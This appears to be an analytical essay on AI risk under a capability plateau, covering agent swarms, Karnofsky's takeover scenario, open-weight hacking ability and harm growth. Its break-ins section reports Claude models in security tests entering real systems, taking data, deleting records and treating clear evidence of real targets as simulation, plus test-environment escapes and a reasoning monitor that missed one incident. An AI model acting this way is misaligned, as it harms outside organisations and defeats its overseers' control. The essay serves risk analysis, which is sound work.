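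The main advantage that much larger teams of agents have shown so far is speed. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they took 30 hours. The larger team was about nine times as fast, although it also used a newer model.

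Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, raises a case that is harder for Naam to answer. Smith points out that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Knowing how much the swarm contributed would require comparing it with a single agent that had the same number of tokens.

The results vary so much because tasks differ in how easily they divide. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models follow the same laws as networks of computers, and that the structure of the task determines how much extra members help. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) reports another study in which teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on some tasks and 70 percent worse on others. Errors multiplied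 up to 17.2 times when agents worked independently, and about 4.4 times when a central checker reviewed their work.

Unfortunately, the search for security flaws is easy to divide among many AI agents. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team let a swarm of agents choose where to look, the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Coordination was much harder in large software projects, where one agent's work depends on another's.

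Naam's argument therefore only partly weakens Karnofsky's. If Naam is right, a million ordinary agents are less likely to invent a weapon no human could. But Karnofsky's scenario depends at least as much on work that is easy to divide among them, such as earning money, breaking into many computers and recruiting allies one at a time. The copies would find it harder to carry out a plan whose parts all depended on each other. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses, so a defence that stopped one might stop them all.

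Adding agents doesn't speed up work that has to happen in sequence, but running each agent faster does. By Amdahl's law, if 5 percent of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent could. Anthropic already sells a mode in which Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. A rebellion would also involve slower work, such as building factories, which faster writing wouldn't speed up much.

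### When an expert's skill is enough

Some disasters need only a fixed level of skill. Suppose half the novices who follow a model's advice on a dangerous process succeed. A perfect adviser could at most double the number of successes. Giving the existing model to a thousand times as many people could multiply the successes by a thousand, if the same share of them wanted to do harm. Once a model reaches that level of skill, who has access to it matters much more than further gains in ability. Novices also need materials and practical experience, which are hard to get, but a cleverer model would not supply the materials.

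A model that could help with an attack may still refuse, and its developer can choose who it helps. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and offers Mythos to organisations that apply for access and pass its checks.

A developer that gives its model away loses most of this control, and cheaper models soon gain the abilities of the leading ones. Moonshot responded to this problem by making its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both from the training of the version it planned to release.

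On Moonshot's own test of attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released version, trained without that material, solved 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The removal would matter more in an attack with several stages. If an attacker had to succeed at five such tasks in a row, and the tasks were independent, the chance of success would fall from 61 to 35 percent, compared with less than half a percent for K3.

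Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in early November and can't recall them. People who download the model can train it further, which might restore some of what Moonshot removed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test by British and American government institutes in which K3's safeguards failed to block hacking and the model helped without objecting.

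Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro does not extend what AI can do, because it remains behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. Moonshot also says open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models. Trailing the leading models also gives little protection against harms that need only a fixed level of skill. An open model three months behind may already have reached that level, and many more people can then use it without supervision.

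One developer also can't do much alone. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that, according to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. An attacker who found Kimi too weak could use DeepSeek's model instead.

### Fewer failures, larger harm

AI can also become more dangerous while failing less often. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for the expected harm from a misaligned model:

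H = ε · r^t

Here ε is the share of the time that the model misbehaves, and the harm from each instance grows by a factor of r every year for t years. A safety benchmark measures only ε, which can't exceed 100 percent, but H has no upper limit.

The formula keeps ε constant, but the same reasoning applies if it falls. Suppose failures halve every year while the harm from each failure triples. Expected harm then grows by 50 percent every year, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The table starts from an invented system that fails at 1 percent of its tasks and does $1,000 of damage with each failure.

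| Year | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | $3,000 | $15 |
| 5 | 0.03% | $243,000 | $76 |
| 10 | 0.001% | $59 million | $577 |

If the system does a million tasks a year, it fails 10,000 times in the first year and about ten times in the last. People would see far fewer accidents and might reasonably think the system had become safer. They would also have fewer small failures to learn from before a very harmful one.

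Fogelson and colleagues expect each failure to do more harm as models become more capable. That growth would stop if ability levelled off, but the harm can also grow because people give the same model more responsibility. An AI system that drafts payments for an accountant to approve can't lose much money, while one that sends them itself can empty the account. As AI does more of the work, employers are also more tempted to drop human approval. A plateau in ability would not stop either trend, and it might encourage them if people came to regard AI as a familiar technology.

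AISI found no clear fall in cheating as models became more capable, so we can't assume that failures will halve every year. If the failure rate stays the same, expected harm rises as fast as the harm each failure causes.

### Break-ins during security tests

Current models have already caused accidents of this kind. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and had added a fourth by September 9. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. It told the model that this was a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and the model entered real systems.

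| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
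| Internal research model | Broke into a company's online application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

None of the first three break-ins required superhuman skill. Anthropic reported that the models used basic techniques, yet the two organisations it had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins. The failures were rare. The first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

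In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

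The incidents show that a model can do real damage while trying to complete an exercise. They are not evidence of the organised hostility Karnofsky imagines, because Anthropic did not find that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

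Other tests have gone wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during testing by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

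Some of this is fixable. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented its four incidents, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models always said first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show how they would behave in a real system. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

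### What a plateau would give defenders

If ability levelled off, defenders, institutions and safety researchers would have time to catch up. This would probably help most with hacking. A model of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a program, and the program's owner can use the same model to find and fix them. If each check removes half of the remaining flaws the model can find, five checks leave about 3 percent. When models keep improving, each release exposes flaws the last one missed, so the owner has to start again. Time helps less with old systems that nobody updates, and programmers keep writing code with new flaws.

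A plateau would also help prevent accidents, by giving safety researchers the time that Anthropic hopes to gain by pacing development. Researchers now have a few months to test a model before they must start on its more capable successor, which may be better at recognising tests. If capability levelled off, findings about one model would stay useful for longer. Researchers could reduce the failure rate while regulators and employers limited the harm a single failure could do. The growth in harm per failure would then depend mainly on how much responsibility people gave AI, which they can control.

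Extra time would help less against biological weapons. Governments could use it to screen orders for dangerous materials and stockpile medicines, but more people would obtain capable models in the meantime, and cheaper chips would let more of them run those models at home. Protecting a population against a new disease also takes much longer than fixing software, since a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

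The number of AI copies could keep growing during a pause in ability. If the stock of chips doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many copies after ten years, even if the software did not improve. The pause would make Karnofsky's scenario less likely only if people used it to find out which systems they could trust, or to make sure they could still shut them down.

Defenders would also have to guess how long the plateau would last, since progress can resume suddenly, as it did with OpenAI's pretraining loss.
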